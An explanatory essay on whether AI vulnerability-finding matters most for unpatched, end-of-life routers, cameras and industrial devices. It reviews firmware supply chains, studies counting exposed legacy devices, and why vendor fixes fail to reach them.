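# Does AI hacking ability matter most for old, unpatched devices?

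## Old connected devices and the question AI raises about them

An embedded device is a product with a built-in computer for one job, such as a home router, a security camera or the controller for a waterworks pump. Millions of these devices run software that nobody updates. AI systems have become good at finding software flaws and using them to break in. Security specialists disagree about whether that ability matters most against neglected devices, where known flaws stay open for years, or against well-defended systems, which used to be too difficult for nearly all attackers. The answer affects what to defend first and which targets to use when testing how well an AI system can hack.

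The dispute sharpened in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Some of those flaws were in well-defended software such as operating systems and internet infrastructure, where thousands of developers had missed them. The security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan discussed the announcement in Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, and a good part of their worry was about fridges, thermostats and industrial equipment. They expect that defenders will probably come out ahead eventually wherever people can confirm and fix a flaw quickly, as they can in phones, browsers and the big internet services; finding a flaw in a device that nobody can update helps its owner much less.

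### How a fix reaches a device

The software built into an embedded device, such as a router, is called firmware. A router's owner normally can't update one program separately, the way a laptop's owner can update a browser, and has to wait for the maker to release a whole new firmware image.

The maker, in turn, depends on other companies. Badola, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors that Don't Lift*, traced the origins of the firmware in 306 home and small-office devices from five brands. A chip supplier such as MediaTek or Qualcomm takes a release of the Linux operating system, strips it down to what the chip needs, adds its own drivers and gives the result to its customers as a development kit. A contract manufacturer builds firmware from the kit, and a brand such as D-Link or TP-Link sells the finished product. A fix for a flaw in the Linux part reaches a device only if the chip supplier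 adds it to the kit, the manufacturer rebuilds the firmware, the brand publishes the new image, and the owner or the owner's internet provider installs it.

Software support often ends early. Badola and colleagues checked 40 development kits and found that 11 used a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that was already unsupported when the chip came out. One device went on sale in 2016 with a 2015 Broadcom chip and a kernel whose support had ended in 2011. Companies further down the supply chain rarely fixed this. In 174 cases where the researchers could compare a product's kernel with the one in the kit's published source code, only 12 products shipped with a newer version. Because five suppliers made nearly 95% of the chips in the sample, the kernel one supplier chooses can end up in many brands' products.

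Even when a chip supplier fixes a flaw, the fix may not reach the products that use its software. The security company ONEKEY (2021) found flaws in the part of Broadcom's software development kit that lets devices on a home network discover one another. Broadcom appears to have patched them as early as 2011, but products that Cisco, Linksys and others released years later still had them.

Updates reach the device through the internet provider, at least when the provider manages the equipment. On a Netgear forum, the customer Usr184 (2020), in *ISP will not update customer owned equipment*, complained that the cable company would not update a modem because the customer owned it. Another user answered that modem makers send new firmware to the providers, who test it and push it out. Under a security notice from the router maker Zyxel, an owner wrote that the former provider no longer supported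 the device because the contract had ended, while Zyxel said that only the provider could support it. In cases like these, an owner can be willing to install a fix but have nobody to get it from, though two complaints are too few to tell how common this is.

End of life is the point after which a maker no longer promises security fixes for a product. A router past that point still works. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines a device as unsupported once its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or updates it. The fact sheet covers edge devices, meaning the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways between a private network and the internet.

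A declared end-of-life date is an imperfect guide, because makers can also neglect products they have never formally retired. A more useful category is the legacy device, which is still in use but no longer receives fixes, whatever its maker has declared. *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both kinds of neglect arising from a single 2017 flaw. Tay and colleagues gathered the 15 Netgear models that their own tests, the original finder or the company had linked to the flaw. Netgear acknowledged seven, patched one of them and left the other six unpatched because they were past end of life. It dismissed three more. The remaining five, which Tay and colleagues had broken into in emulation, appeared in no notice, so their owners had no reason to think anything was wrong. Models like these make up the long tail, a large population of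 many different poorly maintained products, most with few units each.

### Flaws, exploits and the three kinds of "day"

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or procedure that uses it to make a system do something its owner does not want. For example, older firmware for the D-Link DCS-930L device contained a vulnerability for which somebody had published a demonstration script. Tay and colleagues turned the script into an exploit and ran it successfully against a copy of the old firmware. The newest firmware no longer has the flaw.

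Security professionals classify vulnerabilities by how far the maker has got in dealing with them. A zero-day is a flaw with no fix because the maker does not yet know about it or has not had time to act. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Exploit Zero-Day in Discontinued D-Link Devices* describes one that attackers had been exploiting in D-Link's home internet gateways since late November 2025.

An n-day is a publicly known flaw, whether or not a given device has the fix. In 2026 Zyxel announced two flaws in its routers and wireless extenders and released patches for them. Both flaws were n-days for every customer with an affected product, but only those who had not installed the patches were still vulnerable to them.

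A forever-day is a known flaw that will never be fixed on the devices that have it. Schneier (2012), in *Forever-Day Bugs*, took the term from an article about industrial control systems. Many of those systems could not be patched, and some makers just added a workaround to the user manual. Home routers have forever-days too. In February 2025 Zyxel confirmed three flaws in 12 router models, said all 12 had been past end of life for years, and advised owners to buy newer ones or ask their internet provider for help.

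The D-Link gateways had lost support more than five years before the attacks came to light, and D-Link said it would not issue a patch, so the zero-day became a forever-day. Publishing a flaw in a supported product starts a race between owners installing the fix and attackers writing exploits. Owners of the D-Link gateways had no fix to install and could only unplug the devices.

Attackers use only some known flaws. CISA and the security company VulnCheck each keep a list of flaws that attackers have used, called a known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

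### Old, unpatched and easy to enter

People who talk about "legacy" equipment often conflate three properties: the device is old, it lacks available or needed fixes, and an attacker can get into it easily. These properties often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

A new device can be unpatched, like the 2016 product with the 2011 kernel, and so can a device that its maker still supports. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes for Linux kernel flaws took to reach users of Google's supported Pixel phones. Eight fixes had arrived, all after more than 60 days and four after more than 180. Nine others had still not arrived after a median wait of 154 days. The sample is small, but Google both develops Android and sells the phones, so it would probably deliver fixes faster than a maker of cheap cameras.

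The usual way of counting flaws also overstates how many an old device has, because it reads the kernel's version number and looks up every flaw ever recorded for that version. Badola and colleagues found 4,249 distinct flaws this way for the D-Link products in their sample, but only 43 when they searched the source code for the flawed passages. Much of the difference is plausibly real, since a router's cut-down kernel leaves out code such as graphics drivers, and flaws in missing code can do no harm. Some of it may come from the source-code search, which can only recognise flaws for which somebody has written a search template. Even 43 flaws are a concern, since an attacker may need only one.

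Ease of entry depends heavily on settings. A fully supported firewall with the password "admin" is not a legacy device, but it is a soft target, meaning a system that is easy to enter for any reason. Attackers seek out such mistakes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *US and security allies warn Russian attacks on critical infrastructure are ramping up*, reported a government warning that Russian hackers were targeting misconfigured routers at critical infrastructure firms. By contrast, a twenty-year-old factory controller with no network connection is a legacy device and may have many forever-days, but an attacker has to get into the building to use them.

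Whether one of Zyxel's 12 old models is a soft target depends on how it was set up. Zyxel pointed out that remote access is off by default and that an attacker needs a working password. VulnCheck, quoted by SecurityWeek, replied in effect that thousands of the routers were on the open internet anyway, and that factory passwords combined with a known flaw made them "easy targets". A router in that state is a soft target as well as old and unpatched. A hardened target, by contrast, is patched promptly, configured tightly and built with defences against exploitation.

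### What "matter most" can mean

Someone who asks where AI hacking matters most may want to know where attackers will take over the most devices, where they will do the most harm, or where AI makes the largest difference compared with what would have happened without it. The answers can differ widely, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose that without AI, attackers hijack 100,000 old routers a year and break into 2 hardened company networks, and that with AI they hijack 110,000 routers and break into 20 networks. Routers are still by far the larger group of victims, but AI has increased company break-ins tenfold and router hijackings by only a tenth. In absolute terms, AI has added 10,000 router hijackings and 18 company break-ins. If one company break-in does as much harm as 1,000 hijacked routers, total harm is still greater among the routers, by 110,000 to 20,000 measured in hijacked routers,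 but AI has added more harm among the company networks, by 18,000 to 10,000. If a company break-in does only as much harm as 100 hijacked routers, AI has added more harm among the routers, by 10,000 to 1,800.

So the answer can depend on how much weight each kind of break-in is given, and people who build tests have to choose these weights, whether or not they state them. Testers measure an AI system's ability to attack in a simulated network called a cyber range, whose builders can mix neglected routers and hardened servers in any proportion.

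The two kinds of target are also less separate than the example suggests. Attackers can combine hijacked routers into a botnet, a set of devices they control together, and the harm then depends on what the whole set can do. A single old device can also matter a great deal. CISA and its partners warn that state-backed hackers use unsupported edge devices as entry points into modern, supported networks. Counting such a case as one old router leaves out the harm to everything behind it.

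### Four views

Part of the disagreement comes from people having different measures in mind, and part is about facts. Four positions recur.

**AI chiefly endangers devices that cannot be patched.** On this view, AI will find flaws everywhere, but makers of supported software will fix theirs, and the flaws in unsupported devices will stay. A Cisco executive took this position in Euronews' *What Europe's fridge hacks reveal about 'vintage' infrastructure* (2026). Fierce Network's *Cisco rides 'Mythos effect' as AI threats age out old gear* cites a Cisco finding that end-of-life systems accounted for nearly 40% of the 100 flaws attackers targeted most in 2025, though Cisco also sells services that help customers replace old equipment.

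**AI mainly changes what attackers can do to well-defended software.** Breaking into such software used to take rare skill and months of work, which protected it. If a model can find flaws that thousands of developers overlooked, that software loses some of this protection.

**AI mainly speeds up attacks on organisations that neglect the basics.** Attackers still exploit weak passwords, late patches and careless settings, but organisations have less time to fix them. The security company Sophos advises its readers to patch internet-facing equipment within hours rather than weeks. It also warns that devices past end of life, including its own old firewalls, remain permanently exposed.

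**Old devices were already so easy to take over that AI adds little.** An attacker with a list of factory passwords and a published exploit hardly needs a frontier model. Schneier and Raghavan are concerned about unpatchable equipment, but they concede in Schneier on Security that its flaws are easy to find "even without powerful AI".

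## How many unsupported devices are online

All four views depend partly on how many legacy devices there are and how similar they are. Nobody keeps a register of them, so researchers estimate the number by contacting addresses across the internet and identifying the devices that respond. A 2021 count listed about 2.2 million retired devices from just three brands. Perhaps fewer than half of those entries were real, but the method also misses many devices.

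### Counting devices from outside

The internet's older addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try every one. Each address has some 65,000 numbered ports, which work a bit like telephone extensions, with a different service behind each. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report that the company they work for tries roughly 200 important ports every day and takes nine months to get through all the ports at every address.

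When something answers, the scanner requests more data, such as a web page or the opening exchange of an industrial protocol. A router's login page may have the model number in its title, and some industrial controllers send their make, model and firmware version to anyone who asks. Software then identifies the product by comparing the reply with a library of known patterns, called fingerprints. Censys has just over 10,000 of them.

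Censys, Shodan and ZoomEye are device search engines. They scan the internet continuously and let customers search the results, so a researcher can look up a camera model without scanning anything. Their scanners sometimes do more than read a device's greeting. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) observed them using decoy systems and found that they requested details without authorisation.

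The last step, looking up each model in public lists of flaws, is the least certain because many replies give a model but no firmware version. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) describes matching devices to firmware versions and flaws as a problem for the whole method.

### Two million devices from three brands

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices*, chose device models from manufacturers' lists of retired products. They started with 287 D-Link models in June 2020 and added TP-Link, Netgear and more D-Link models in November, for a total of 894. They looked up each model in ZoomEye once a week until 10 May 2021.

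The final search found 2,166,088 devices from 159 of the 894 models. About 1.11 million were routers. Another 984,000 were internet cameras, all but one of them made by D-Link. The United States had the most devices, followed by Brazil and Pakistan.

The number stayed level apart from a jump when the researchers added models, though they had thought it might fall steadily as people replaced old equipment. One reason may be that shops were still selling the products. Amazon, for example, had 40 of D-Link's retired models on sale. Nearly 300,000 devices had been past end of life for more than five years. That figure leaves out TP-Link, which gives no end-of-life dates, so the real number was probably higher. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* notes that network hardware often stays in use for six, eight or even ten years.

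Wang and colleagues then looked for known flaws only in D-Link products, because D-Link had the most complete records. They found 294. Of these, 68 had no number in CVE, the standard public list of flaws, and the researchers found them only because someone had published an exploit. The team checked that the flaws were real by emulating the firmware, reading its disassembled code or testing devices they had bought.

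Most of the flaws (182 of 294) were discovered after support for the affected product ended. Of the 1,272,156 D-Link devices online, 1,172,443 (92%) were models with at least one known flaw, and 518,936 were models with a flaw in the highest risk class.

D-Link sometimes fixed retired products, but haphazardly. Wang and colleagues took six flaws that D-Link had fixed late and searched for them in the firmware of other retired models. They found 97 cases, counting a model once for each flaw it had. The fixes worked in 28 cases and failed in 17, and D-Link had issued no fix in the other 52. D-Link fixed one access point in 2013, but a 2015 release no longer included the fix. The researchers also bought a DIR-818LW router and could not install two of the updates on D-Link's site. One was identical to the file for a different hardware version, so D-Link had probably posted the wrong file.

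The team later tracked devices from the same three brands for more than two years. *An Empirical Study on the Insecurity of End-of-Life (EoL) IoT Devices* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2023) reported more than 3 million active devices. More than 1 million of them were over five years past end of life, and more than 2 million were vulnerable.

### How many of those devices are real

Wang and colleagues first tested three search engines on ten randomly chosen device models, and the results differed widely. For the D-Link DCS-5009L camera, BinaryEdge listed 84 devices, Shodan 213 and ZoomEye 8,486.

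The researchers then contacted up to 500 of the listed addresses for each model to check whether the right product was still there. They could confirm only 24% to 70% of ZoomEye's entries, depending on the model. For the DCS-5009L the rate was 24%, which implies about 2,000 real cameras, still 17 times the 118 they confirmed from Shodan. Shodan had no entries for four of the ten models. Wang and colleagues chose ZoomEye because it found the most real devices, despite its many false entries.

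A later test also found that most of ZoomEye's records were out of date. In August 2024, Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in several search engines and checked whether the listed services still answered. Only 10% of ZoomEye's did, compared with 68% of Shodan's and 92% of Censys's, and some of ZoomEye's records were more than three years old. The researchers were testing their employer's competitors, but their ZoomEye result fits what Wang and colleagues had found.

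Old records can make one device look like several. Internet providers often change a home connection's address, so a router whose address has changed three times can appear in a database as four routers. Wang and colleagues tried to remove outdated entries by contacting the listed addresses during each search, but they counted any reply as evidence that the device was still online. The reply could have come from another customer's equipment that had since been given the address. ZoomEye also supplied at most 10,000 detailed records, so if a model had more than 100,000 entries, most of them probably went unchecked.

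Across all ten models in the trial, about 44% of ZoomEye's entries were real. Applying that rate to the final count of 2.17 million gives a rough estimate of 940,000. This is probably too low, since the weekly checks must have removed some dead entries. The ten models were also fairly uncommon, and the rate for the most common models could be different. I would still treat one million as a reasonable low estimate for these three brands and two million as a high one.

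The count also leaves out many devices. It covers only three brands, and only products the makers had formally retired on their US websites or lists. ZoomEye may also have lacked fingerprints for some of the 735 models it never found. A scanner's location also affects which devices it finds. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues scanned from seven networks and found that a single location misses, on average, 1.6% to 8.4% of hosts offering ordinary web pages and 8.3% to 18.2% of those offering SSH, a remote-login service.

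Scans probably miss the most devices inside people's homes. A home router normally shares one public address among all the devices in the house, so a scan detects the router at most. A camera behind the router shows up only if a person or a setting has opened a path to it. People often want to watch their cameras from elsewhere, which may be why cameras make up 45% of the devices found. Routers that don't respond to unsolicited traffic don't show up either. A scan therefore comes closer to counting the devices a remote attacker can reach directly than all the devices that exist. An attacker already inside a home or office network can reach many more.

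The newer addressing system, IPv6, makes counting harder still because it has too many addresses to scan them all. It can also give each household device its own public address, leaving only a firewall to block outside connections. According to *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025), earlier scans of home IPv6 networks covered only the routers. The paper cites a laboratory study of ten such routers, most of which left the firewall off by default. Some devices that couldn't be reached under IPv4 may now be reachable without appearing in any of the older counts.

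The 92% figure describes models rather than individual devices, and whether a particular device is vulnerable depends on its firmware, hardware version and settings. Wang and colleagues also give a stricter figure, which they used to estimate how much junk traffic a botnet could send: 212,403 devices, about one in six of D-Link's total, belonged to 12 models with a flaw that could give an attacker full control even if the owner had installed the newest firmware. So the share of D-Link's retired devices that were vulnerable to a known flaw was probably between a sixth and nine-tenths.

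### Other counts, from 2022 to 2026

Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices*, judged whether systems were neglected by how they responded rather than by manufacturers' lists. In December 2023 they scanned for eight protocols common in connected and industrial devices. They found 1,019,887 systems and classed 675,896 as neglected, obsolete or abandoned because of faults such as old software or a missing password check.

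That total isn't a count of legacy devices. Nearly 425,000 of the systems were message brokers, programs that pass messages between devices and can run on an ordinary server. The most relevant systems were about 150,000 routers from two product families. Anyone who queried them could find out what they were.

Counts also depend on which products the scanners look for. Shadowserver (2026), a nonprofit that scans the internet daily, reported in March that it had found more than 511,000 out-of-support copies of Microsoft's web server. Another of its 2026 posts, about end-of-life devices and applications, gave a total of just over 57,500 addresses in its reports on exposed web services. Including one more product can therefore change a total substantially. Microsoft's web server isn't an embedded device, so the larger figure also shows that a great deal of neglected software runs on ordinary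 servers.

A count of exposed devices is easily mistaken for a count of unsupported ones. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page includes a September 2026 report that more than 122,500 MikroTik routers had their remote-login service open to the internet while attackers were exploiting new flaws. MikroTik had emergency patches available, so those routers were not necessarily legacy devices. Cybersecurity Dive reported VulnCheck's finding that more than four in ten of the flaws exploited in 2025 were in products at or probably past end of life, but that share of flaws can't be converted into a number of devices.

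**Industrial equipment.** *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) searched Shodan for 15 industrial protocols and found 68,243 exposed devices. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) searched Censys data for 17 protocols and found about 150,000. Some of the difference is probably because Censys scans more ports, and many control systems don't use the standard ones.

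Many of these systems are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues estimated that honeypots made up about 15% of the exposed systems in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. Removing them would leave roughly 110,000 to 130,000 real systems.

Poor fingerprints can cause much larger errors. Durumeric and colleagues found that Shodan listed 216,000 systems as running CODESYS, a type of industrial control software, when only about 2,600 were real. Shodan was matching replies that contained the words "operating" and "system", which also appear on many ordinary web pages.

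Even careful counts can differ a lot. Censys confirmed about 8,400 exposed fuel-tank gauges in August 2024, while Shadowserver reported just over 1,000 in 2026, 909 of them in the United States. Owners may have disconnected some gauges, or the two organisations may have counted differently. Exposure can fall fast when somebody contacts the owners. In October 2024 Censys found that anyone could operate control screens for the water systems of 268 US towns and cities without logging in. The US Environmental Protection Agency worked with the utilities and got more than 97% of the screens off the internet.

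Rodda and Mavroudis also checked firmware versions and found that about 1,200 controllers from one Rockwell Automation product line still had a serious flaw that had been public since January 2018. Roughly half of the Siemens controllers they examined also lacked fixes. Owners were responsible for much of this neglect, because they had not installed newer firmware that the makers had released.

**Homes and offices.** Researchers can learn about devices behind a router from the traffic those devices send. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) used the version numbers that smart-home devices include in their web requests. Copies of cURL, a common program for transferring data, lacked fixes for a median of 28 serious flaws when they were 25 releases out of date. Copies 80 releases out of date were about 12 years old. The flaw counts rely on version numbers alone, so they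 may be far too high.

Fraunhofer ISI's *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors* summarises Frank Ebbers's research on the age of installed firmware. The average age was 299 days in Singapore, 477 in Malaysia and 716 in Japan. Old firmware can still be the newest that the maker offers, so age alone doesn't show whether the owner, the maker or neither has been neglectful.

Forescout (2026), which sells security products for connected devices, found that printers, network switches and desk phones were the equipment inside organisations most likely to have outdated or unsupported firmware. An internet scan would miss most of these, since they normally sit behind a firewall.

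### A few very common models and a long tail

A total of one or two million devices could consist of a few very common models or thousands of rare ones. An attacker with a working exploit for a common model can use it on many devices, while rare models may each need separate work. Wang and colleagues published enough figures to show roughly how D-Link devices were spread across models.

| D-Link model | Type | Devices found, May 2021 | Share of D-Link total |
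|---|---|---:|---:|
| DCS-932L | Camera | 179,806 | 14.1% |
| DCS-930L | Camera | 141,027 | 11.1% |
| DSL-2640B | Router | 125,907 | 9.9% |
| DIR-600 | Router | 31,507 | 2.5% |
| DIR-850L | Router | 11,190 | 0.9% |
| DIR-645 | Router | 1,434 | 0.1% |
| DIR-825 | Router | 187 | Under 0.1% |

The top three models in the table account for 35% of the D-Link devices online, which belonged to 111 models. Devices more than five years past end of life were even more concentrated, with the DSL-2640B alone accounting for 43% of them. They belonged to 73 models, but only 19 of those models had more than 1,000 devices each. The other 54 models had at most 54,000 devices in total, less than a fifth of the devices in this group.

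These figures probably understate the tail, because they cover only three large brands and the models that ZoomEye could recognise. Industrial equipment looks much more varied. Rodda and Mavroudis searched for devices using Modbus, a common industrial protocol, and about a fifth of those they found gave some identifying information. These 4,967 devices included 706 different products, an average of seven devices per product. Some devices gave only the maker's name, so the true number of products may be higher.

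Rare models also seem to get less attention from people who look for flaws. The 59 D-Link models with a known flaw averaged about 20,000 devices online each, while the 52 without one averaged about 1,900. It seems more likely that few people had examined the rare models than that those models are safer.

The number of models only roughly indicates how much work an attacker faces. A single model, such as the DIR-818LW, can come in several hardware versions with different firmware, and an exploit for one may fail on another. But different models also share code. Wang and colleagues found one flaw in 31 retired D-Link models, only four of which were on the US government's list of affected products. Many devices that seem rare when each model is counted separately may therefore have the same flaw.

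## Why known flaws in these devices stay open

When several device models share code, a flaw in that code affects all of them, but a fix has to reach each model separately. The person who finds the flaw usually tests only the devices at hand, and the maker may check only some of its other models. Models past end of life often get no fix. If a fix does come out, it may be incomplete, and many owners never install it.

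### Fifteen Netgear models and one patch

The 15 Netgear models linked to the 2017 flaw, CVE-2017-6334, show how models get left out of flaw reports and vendor notices. The finder reported the flaw in four versions of the DGN2200 router. Netgear confirmed it in version 1, said that two other versions were not vulnerable, and said that version 2 did not exist. Its final notice added six vulnerable models, apparently from its own tests, which brought the total named by the finder or Netgear to ten.

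The other five models came from the emulation tests by Tay and colleagues, in which the public exploit worked on all five and on the DGN2200 version 1.

| What happened to the model | Models |
|---|---:|
| Netgear confirmed the flaw and released a patch | 1 |
| Netgear confirmed the flaw but had ended support | 6 |
| Netgear said the model was not vulnerable | 2 |
| Netgear said the model did not exist | 1 |
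| Nobody reported the model, but the exploit worked in emulation | 5 |
| Total | 15 |

At least 11 of the 14 unpatched models were vulnerable, according to Netgear's statement or the emulation. The other three are uncertain because the finder and Netgear disagreed about them. Owners of the six unsupported models could at least read the notice and replace their routers, but owners of the five unreported models had no reason to replace theirs.

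### Old exploits against 566 models

To find out how common such gaps are, Tay and colleagues collected 9,156 firmware images for routers and cameras from eight brands. They tried to run the images in an emulator, a program that imitates enough of a device's hardware to run its software on an ordinary computer. This worked for 3,569 images from 566 models. They then tried 54 public exploits, dating from 2010 to 2025, against every working image. They took 26 of the exploits from a public collection and wrote the other 28 from published reports, choosing only flaws that an average programmer could write an exploit for in less than a day.

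A device model can have a dozen firmware versions with the same flaw, so the researchers counted each combination of model and exploit once. They found 467 pairs across 312 models, or 55% of the models they tested. For 422 of the pairs, involving 290 models, they found no earlier public statement that the model had the flaw.

Installing the newest firmware would often not have fixed the flaw. In 260 of the undisclosed pairs of model and flaw, the exploit still worked on the latest version the researchers had. These pairs involved 181 models, and a ZoomEye search suggested that about 1.04 million of these devices were online. By comparison, the makers' own notices covered 107 pairs, corresponding to roughly 250,000 devices online.

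Even after being notified, makers patched only 54 of the 107 disclosed pairs. Support status explains most of the difference. The model was still supported in 47 of the 54 patched pairs, but past end of life in 39 of the 53 unpatched ones.

In 328 of the 467 pairs, the flaw became known after support for the model had ended. Discoveries did not slow until about three or four years after that date. A router with no known flaws when its maker ends support can therefore become an easy target later, even though the router itself hasn't changed.

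The exploits worked on 110 of 161 Asus models and 90 of 141 Netgear models, but on none of the 34 TP-Link models. TP-Link's result is weak evidence that its models are safe, because only two of the 54 exploits were for TP-Link products.

### How reliable the counts are

The number of affected models is probably an undercount. About 61% of the images would not run in the emulator, so nobody knows whether the exploits would have worked on them. The emulator also runs only part of a device's software, such as the program behind its settings page, and an exploit that fails there may still work on the real product. The 54 exploits are also a small sample compared with the roughly 2,400 results Tay and colleagues got when they searched the CVE list for the word "router".

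Some of the pairs of firmware image and exploit that the researchers found are false alarms. They recorded 2,191 successful pairs, but they got the emulated device to run a command in only 393. In the others, the device's software crashed or stopped responding. A crash often means that an attacker could go further, but not always, and sometimes the emulator causes it. The researchers examined the 50 images with the most apparent successes and threw out 27 because the emulation was faulty. They checked the remaining crashes by comparing them with crashes from known cases.

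In a final test, the researchers checked 60 of the 422 undisclosed pairs by hand and confirmed 47, or 78%, although the paper gives 81.7%. Four of the 13 failures could not be reproduced. The other nine were real crashes in unrelated code, so those models had a different flaw from the one being tested for. If 78% is typical, about 330 of the 422 pairs are correct. The published figure is therefore not a strict minimum, although the untested firmware probably contains more vulnerable models than the false alarms add.

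The estimate of 1.04 million devices is much less certain. The researchers searched ZoomEye once a week for four weeks in April and May 2025 and averaged the results. Their 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.24 million doesn't account for ZoomEye's outdated records. If only about 44% of the entries were real, as in the trial by Wang and colleagues, there would be about 460,000 devices. That figure is too low if the 2025 count already excluded some dead entries, and it leaves out devices behind a home router or firewall. The 1.04 million also probably overlaps heavily with Wang and colleagues' count of retired devices, so adding the two would be a mistake.

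Some of the exploits work only for a logged-in user, so a stranger could not necessarily take over every device on the list. The researchers' software logged in to the emulated devices automatically, but an attacker would need the real password. In many homes that password offers little protection. *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (Stahie, 2025) reports a survey by the comparison site Broadband Genie in which 81% of 3,242 broadband users had kept the router's default administrator password.

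### Supported models go unfixed too

Known flaws also stay open in models that still receive updates. Tay and colleagues found 41 exploits that worked on at least one retired model, and 13 of them also worked on a model that was still supported. In February 2024, for example, a public report linked a flaw to the Asus RT-AC68U, a router past end of life. The report did not mention the RT-AC58U, which had the same flaw and received updates until December of that year. The researchers compared the two models' web server programs and found that 60% of the functions had more than 95% of their code in common, so one fix would probably have worked for both with little extra work.

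Many of the retired models were still supported when the exploits came out. The researchers count 139 such models, of which 109, with about 850,000 devices online, have had neither a notice nor a patch. These numbers are less reliable than the main results. The paper also gives 139 as the number of pairs found before end of life, so the researchers may have confused models with pairs, and the estimate of devices online for the whole group lies outside its own confidence interval. The pattern is still plausible, because a maker that ignores a report for long enough will eventually be able to refuse a fix on the usual grounds that the product is no longer supported.

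Makers also differ in what they announce. TP-Link publishes notices only for flaws it rates as critical. In June 2025 the US government's vulnerability database listed a flaw in D-Link's DIR-632 router, with a link to a working demonstration. By the end of September Tay and colleagues could find no notice or patch on D-Link's website, and ZoomEye listed more than 150,000 of the routers. Chip flaws are even harder for outsiders to trace. Broadcom has given device makers a fix for one Wi-Fi flaw, but ThaiCERT's *Broadcom Wi-Fi Chipset Vulnerability Allows Disruption of 5 GHz Networks* notes that it is unclear which other brands use the chip.

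The security company NetRise followed a single flaw for much longer. In 2014 a researcher published an attack called Pixie Dust, which lets someone within Wi-Fi range join a network without its password. It works on devices with a badly made version of Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a feature for connecting new gadgets easily. In 2025 NetRise reported that 24 routers, range extenders and similar products from six makers had shipped with vulnerable firmware. According to Tom's Hardware's *A wireless device exploit uncovered 11 years ago still hasn't been fixed*, the makers released that firmware an average of 7.7 years after the attack became public.

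Only four of the 24 products received a patch, on average 9.6 years after publication. Seven reached end of life without one. The other 13 were still supported and still vulnerable, so most of the 20 unpatched products were not old equipment their makers had abandoned. Half of the 24 were TP-Link products, which is another reason to give little weight to TP-Link's clean result in the emulation study.

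NetRise's sample can't show how common the flaw is, because NetRise chose products that had the setup feature and whose firmware it could obtain, then listed only the vulnerable ones. Pixie Dust is also poorly suited to building a botnet because, as Help Net Security's *Many networking devices are still vulnerable to pixie dust attack* points out, the attacker has to be nearby. The study is more useful as evidence of how badly makers inform their customers. Some release notes said only "Fixed some security vulnerability", and on some products the settings page appeared to turn the feature off while the firmware remained open to attack, so even a careful owner could not have known whether the device was still vulnerable.

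### Fixes that don't fix the flaw

Wang and colleagues had already found late D-Link patches that did not work. D-Link also announced that a July 2019 update fixed a flaw in its DCS-5009L camera, but Tay and colleagues could not find that version anywhere, including on D-Link's website. The newest firmware available had a higher version number than the one D-Link had called vulnerable, yet the exploit still worked on it. D-Link may have made the fix and never published it, or it may have listed the wrong version as fixed, but in either case owners had no working patch to install.

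A patch can also fix only part of a problem. Forescout examined TP-Link's fix for a 2024 flaw in a business router and found that some of the risk remained. TP-Link gave the remaining weakness its own CVE entry in 2025. Forescout could not take over the router with that weakness alone, so the patch had helped.

Outright failures of this kind seem uncommon. Tay and colleagues report only one clear case, the camera, and far more models get no fix than get a bad one.

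### Old kernels contain fewer flaws than their version numbers suggest

As with D-Link, the number of flaws fell sharply for all five brands when Badola and colleagues searched the source code. Estimates based on version numbers ranged from 3,732 to 4,454 kernel flaws per brand, while the search found between 22 and 43. Each figure covers all of a brand's products in the sample, so a single router would have at most that many and probably fewer.

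Some of the flaws that the source-code search found most often were in basic networking code, which a router plausibly uses, but nobody tested whether an attacker could reach or use any of them. The 22 to 43 flaws are present in the source code, and the number that are exploitable on a real device is unknown. It could be lower, partly because a maker may have fixed a flaw in its own way, which the search would not detect. But the search could also have missed flaws. Of the 174 products for which the researchers could compare the firmware with the published source code, 77 had an older kernel in the firmware, so the code they searched was not always the code on the device.

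An earlier German study, Fraunhofer FKIE (2022), supports the same conclusion. More than 70% of the kernels in its sample of home routers had passed end of life. Filtering out flaws that probably did not apply drastically reduced the number of flaws, but most routers still had at least one potential flaw rated critical.

The routers may still be unsafe even though most of the kernel flaws are ruled out on inspection. Tay and colleagues mainly used exploits against other software, such as the web server behind the settings page, which a count of kernel flaws leaves out. A working exploit against one model is much better evidence of which devices to worry about than thousands of flaws inferred from a version number.

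### Updates that owners never install

In the Broadband Genie survey, 84% of users said they had never updated their router. This somewhat overstates the problem because some routers update themselves, as Insurance Business' *Brokers urged to address router security gaps in UK homes* mentions. Their owners could have the latest firmware without ever having installed it. But 73% of those surveyed did not know why they would need to change any router settings, so people whose routers don't update automatically probably seldom update them by hand.

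Measurements of devices also suggest long delays in updating. *CROSSCON* (2024), a paper from a project on securing connected devices, cites an analysis of 1,061,284 devices whose installed firmware was 19.2 months old on average. SecurityBrief Asia describes research on internet-exposed network equipment in Australia that confirmed patches for flaws found since 2019 on fewer than 10% of devices. Neither figure separates owners who ignored an update from owners who had none to install.

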